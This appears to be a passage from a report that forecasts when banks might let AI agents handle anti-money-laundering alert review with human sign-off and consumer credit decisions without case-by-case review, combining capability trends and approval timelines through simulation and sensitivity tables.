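| Deployment stage | Action with human sign-off | Action without case-by-case review |
| Final errors the bank accepts | 1% | 1% |
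| Success rate the system needs | 95% | 99% |

The 1% error limit is an assumption, since US supervisors publish no figure. The system can be wrong on 5% of alerts if reviewers catch 80% of its errors, because the errors they miss then amount to 1% of alerts. It has to reach 95% accuracy on suspicious and harmless alerts separately.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors than that. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that staff stop noticing mistakes when a model is usually right. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the system needs a 98% success rate.

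The credit forecast is about a language-model agent that handles the whole application. Banks already use other kinds of models in lending. According to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025), some banks have deployed sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting.

### Inputs for alert review

Each input in the table is measured, inferred from a measurement, or assumed. The low and high values are meant as 10th and 90th percentiles, so the bank thinks the result has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low value and the same chance of exceeding the high value.

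| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 months | 3.6 months | 6 months | Low and central measured, high assumed |
| Benchmark date (95% success on one-hour tasks) | Already reached | January 2027 | August 2027 | Inferred |
| Real-work gap | 2 times | 16 times | 64 times | Central inferred, low and high assumed |
| Validation and permission | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | Assumed |
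| Installation | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Assumed |

The high doubling time allows for a gradual slide back towards METR's seven-month trend.

The three benchmark dates use a 3.6-month doubling time and differ only in the curve that links success to task length. The low date assumes a constant failure rate. On that curve, public models already reach 95% success on two-hour tasks, which is one doubling more than the forecast requires. The other two dates use the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The slope for Claude Mythos Preview leaves 0.5 doublings to go, and the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves 2.4. The Opus slope puts today's 95% horizon at about 12 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so the August date from the Opus slope is probably too late.

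The gap is the least certain input. Its central value comes from the 13-fold to 33-fold range for work inside OpenAI, and nobody has published an equivalent for banks. The gap could be much smaller for alerts, because the task agents did best in OpenAI's measurements was watching training runs for problems, which is probably the closest to alert review. Gaps of 2, 16 and 64 times equal one, four and six doublings, or 4, 14 and 22 months at the current pace.

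With the central values, the reliability date is 4.5 doublings away, in March 2028. We can compare this with research on alerts themselves, where the best system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* had an F1 score of 0.62 at picking out alerts to escalate. If its recall was also 0.62 and the odds of catching a suspicious alert double every four to seven months, it would reach 95% recall between June 2027 and May 2028. That range includes March 2028, though a bank can also raise recall by sending investigators more false alarms.

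Suppliers' claims suggest a much earlier date. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports that a new agent platform resolves up to 95% of alerts from checks against sanctions lists, lists of politically exposed people and news reports. But that figure doesn't show how many alerts were resolved correctly, and comparing a name with a list is a narrower task than investigating a pattern of payments. The claimed 83% cut in review time is more believable, because it would leave analysts about ten minutes for checking out of every hour they now spend on review.

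The high value for validation allows for one failed attempt and a six-month repeat. A bank can't count on examiners overlooking the system in the meantime. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in every routine examination.

### What can overlap and what must wait

While the bank waits for a good enough model, it can sign a supplier contract, have analysts grade past alerts, run a pilot and connect the agent to its records with read-only access. The final validation test must use the version that will go live, so it has to wait for that model. Approval depends on the test results, and no live alert should reach the agent before approval.

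The central case assumes that installation starts after approval. A bank that did half of the installation during validation would save six months, but that saving is less dependable than it looks because the bank couldn't start moving alerts over until both jobs were finished. On the inputs above, validation and the first half of installation each have a 70% chance of taking nine months or less. If the two are independent, there is a 49% chance that both finish within nine months.

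Project planners call this merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, warns about it in its scheduling guidance. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains that the date of a merge point is "determined by the latest merging path".

### Combining the stages by simulation

GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* shows the usual starting point for building a house: a minimum, most likely and maximum duration for each job, such as three, four and six days to install drywall. A computer then "builds" the house thousands of times with randomly chosen durations. The same method works for the alert forecast:

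1. Draw a doubling time, giving the low value a 30% chance, the central value 40% and the high value 30%. (This is a common shortcut when the low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles.)
2. Draw a benchmark curve and a real-work gap in the same way. Add up their doublings and multiply by the doubling time to get the months until the reliability date.
3. Draw durations for validation and installation, and add them.
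4. In one run out of 20, record "never" instead of a date.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile.

One run might draw a six-month doubling time, the central curve and a twofold gap. The reliability date is then 1.5 doublings, or nine months, away. Validation takes another nine months and installation 24, so routine use starts after 42 months, in May 2030.

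Five inputs with three values each give only 243 combinations, so a spreadsheet can list them all with their probabilities and avoid random noise. The results here come from such lists.

Treating the low and high values as absolute limits would make the range too narrow. According to GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, experts' ranges have been shown to cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes.

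The 5% chance of "never" is an assumption. The bank might decide that analysts and a conventional scoring model are good enough, or it might skip sign-off and go straight to a later stage.

| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with human sign-off | December 2028 | May 2030 | May 2032 | 5% |

Working in months makes the calculation easy to reproduce, but the inputs aren't nearly that precise. "Around 2030, give or take two years" would be a fair summary for the bank's board.

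### Why the central values don't add up to the median

Added together, the central values give 37 months, or December 2029. The median is about four months later.

The median of a total generally isn't the sum of its parts' medians, so this calculation adds averages instead. Most of these inputs can overrun by more than they can finish early, which raises their averages above their central values. Installation is 6 months shorter than its central value in the low case and 12 months longer in the high case, so it averages 13.8 months rather than 12. Validation averages 9.9 months rather than 9, and the wait for reliability 17.9 rather than 16.2. These averages add up to almost 42 months. The median of a total with several parts is usually close to its average, and here it is about 41 months. Including the chance of "never" makes the median about a month later.

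Koellner (2023), in *Spread Thin Managing CV*, treats a project's total as a convolution, which combines every possible value of one part with every possible value of the others. The result depends on whether the parts vary independently.

Several parts of the forecast can run late together because they share a cause. Slow AI progress, meaning a longer doubling time, delays both the benchmark date and the closing of the real-work gap, so the simulation draws the doubling time once per run. The bank itself can also be a shared cause. If its customer databases conflict, validation and installation will probably both be slow. If the simulation draws these two times separately, both are at their high values in 9% of runs. If one draw sets both, that rises to 30%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles move out to August 2028 and August 2032. The range between them widens from 41 months to 48, while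 the median moves by less than a month.

A bank can list such causes by name and simulate them directly. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes how GAO did this for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas. GAO interviewed 14 experts and built the simulation mainly from 18 "risk drivers", instead of guessing a separate range for every task.

### Consumer credit without case-by-case review

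The credit forecast uses the same doubling times and real-work gaps, but the required success rate is higher and the lender has to go through the sign-off stage first.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date (99% success on one-hour tasks) | April 2027 | December 2027 | October 2028 | Inferred |
| First validation and permission, for sign-off | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | Assumed |
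| Installation, for sign-off | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Assumed |
| Results with sign-off, second approval and expansion | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | Assumed |

The first approval takes three months longer than it does for alerts because validators also have to test the stated reasons for refusal and compare error rates between groups of customers. The second approval is likely to get closer attention, because removing the reviewer can move the same model into a higher risk tier under the OCC's framework.

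The lender can ask for the second approval only when the agent is 99% reliable on its own applications and sign-off is routine. Sign-off can begin at 95% reliability, as it does for alerts. The simulation estimates when each condition will be met, takes the later date, and adds the time needed for the final stage.

The sign-off path finishes last in 96% of runs. With the central values, the agent reaches 99% reliability about 11 months after it reaches 95%, while approval and installation for sign-off take 24 months. The extra reliability therefore usually adds no delay, provided the lender starts approval and installation without waiting for it. Waiting would delay the lender by those 11 months.

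Even requiring a 99.9% success rate would delay the central date by only about two months, if the agent can reach that rate at all and the real-work gap is no wider at very high success rates.

The 20% chance of "never" is also an assumption. It is higher than the chance for alerts because a conventional scoring model, paired with an agent that only reads the documents, may remain the better choice.

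| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, without case-by-case review | December 2030 | January 2033 | No date | 20% |

In a fifth of the runs, the lender never hands over the work, so the overall 90th percentile has no date. Among the runs in which it does, the median is July 2032 and the 90th percentile is mid-2034. If the chance of never handing over the work were 10% instead of 20%, the overall median would be about three months earlier.

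### Which input moves the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The first five rows apply to both forecasts.

| Input | Change at the low value | Change at the high value | Total swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 months earlier | 11 months later | 14 months |
| Curve linking success to task length | 5 months earlier | 7 months later | 12 months |
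| Real-work gap | 11 months earlier | 7 months later | 18 months |
| First validation and permission | 3 months earlier | 6 months later | 9 months |
| Installation | 6 months earlier | 12 months later | 18 months |
| Results, second approval and expansion (credit only) | 12 months earlier | 12 months later | 24 months |

For alerts, the real-work gap and installation matter equally. The bank can reduce its uncertainty about the gap within a few months by testing models on its own files, so the gap is the better place to start. For credit, the final stage matters most, and it depends largely on the lender's decisions.

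In the central forecast, halving the doubling time to 1.8 months brings both dates forward by eight months, while cutting validation by six months brings them forward by six. Faster AI progress therefore matters more in this forecast than a modest change in validation, contrary to what bankers sometimes argue.

Halving the doubling time halves the remaining wait for the reliability date, so it saves more than six months only if that wait is longer than a year. In about a third of the runs the wait is shorter, and validation then matters more. A planner who left out the real-work gap would put the reliability date in January 2027 and conclude that faster progress saves just one month.

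Faster progress can save only a limited amount of time. Even if a good enough model came out tomorrow, the central durations would still put routine use in August 2028 for alerts and November 2030 for credit.

### When to update

When new evidence arrives, the bank should change an input and rerun the simulation. Changing the final date directly makes it easy to count the same news twice. The effects below are for the central alert forecast.

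| Observation | Input to change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Several new models on the same tasks imply a different doubling time | Doubling time | 4.5 months for each month of change |
| Tests on the bank's own files give a different gap | Real-work gap | 3.6 months for each factor of two |
| Reviewers catch half of the planted errors instead of 80% | Required success rate | 6 months later |
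| The system fails validation and needs a full repeat | Validation | 6 months later |
| US agencies publish specific guidance on agents | Validation and permission | Depends on the terms |
| Well over 9% of UK firms let agents approve customer outcomes or start payments in 2027 | Installation and the chance of "never" | Earlier |

A request for comment alone, such as the one the OCC and the other agencies planned in April, should not change the forecast date, because the answers could lead to stricter rules, looser rules or none. A published draft of the rules would be a better reason to update.

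Public tests can show whether progress carries over to investigations. *AMLBench* gives every model the same instructions, tools and workflow, so a better result from a newer model reflects the model rather than the software around it. Because the cases involve cryptocurrency, a better result should prompt the bank to retest models on its own files rather than change the gap directly. The same applies if a model meets the standard for employees in a later round of Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

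One record result is rarely enough to justify revising a forecast, and Cotra's forecast became less accurate after a revision that relied heavily on one. Updating quarterly would usually give the bank time to see results from a second or third model.

### Common mistakes

The errors in this table are also for the central alert forecast, unless the row mentions credit.

| Mistake | How to recognise it | Effect |
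|---|---|---|
| Using the date of 50% success as the reliability date | The forecast implies that agents could have taken over one-hour alerts in February 2025 | About 3 years too early |
| Leaving out the real-work gap | The benchmark date and the reliability date are the same | 14 months too early |
| Comparing a 50% benchmark horizon with an 80% horizon on real work, then adding a delay for reliability | The gap is over 100 times | 11 months too late |
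| Adding approval to an adoption lag that already includes it | Two approval periods for the same stage | 9 months too late |
| Treating the monthly workload as one long task | The bank is waiting for a model with a month-long horizon | Too late |
| Adding up central values | One date with no range | 4 months too early |
| Drawing parts with a shared cause separately | Validation is as likely to be quick when installation is slow as when it is quick | Range 7 months too narrow |
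| Leaving out runs that end in "never" | The credit forecast has a date for the 90th percentile | Credit median 5 to 6 months too early |
| Restarting the trend from each record | The forecast jumps after every major release | Usually too early |
| Not stating the deployment stage | A pilot and an agent acting alone would both make the forecast correct | Nobody can score it |
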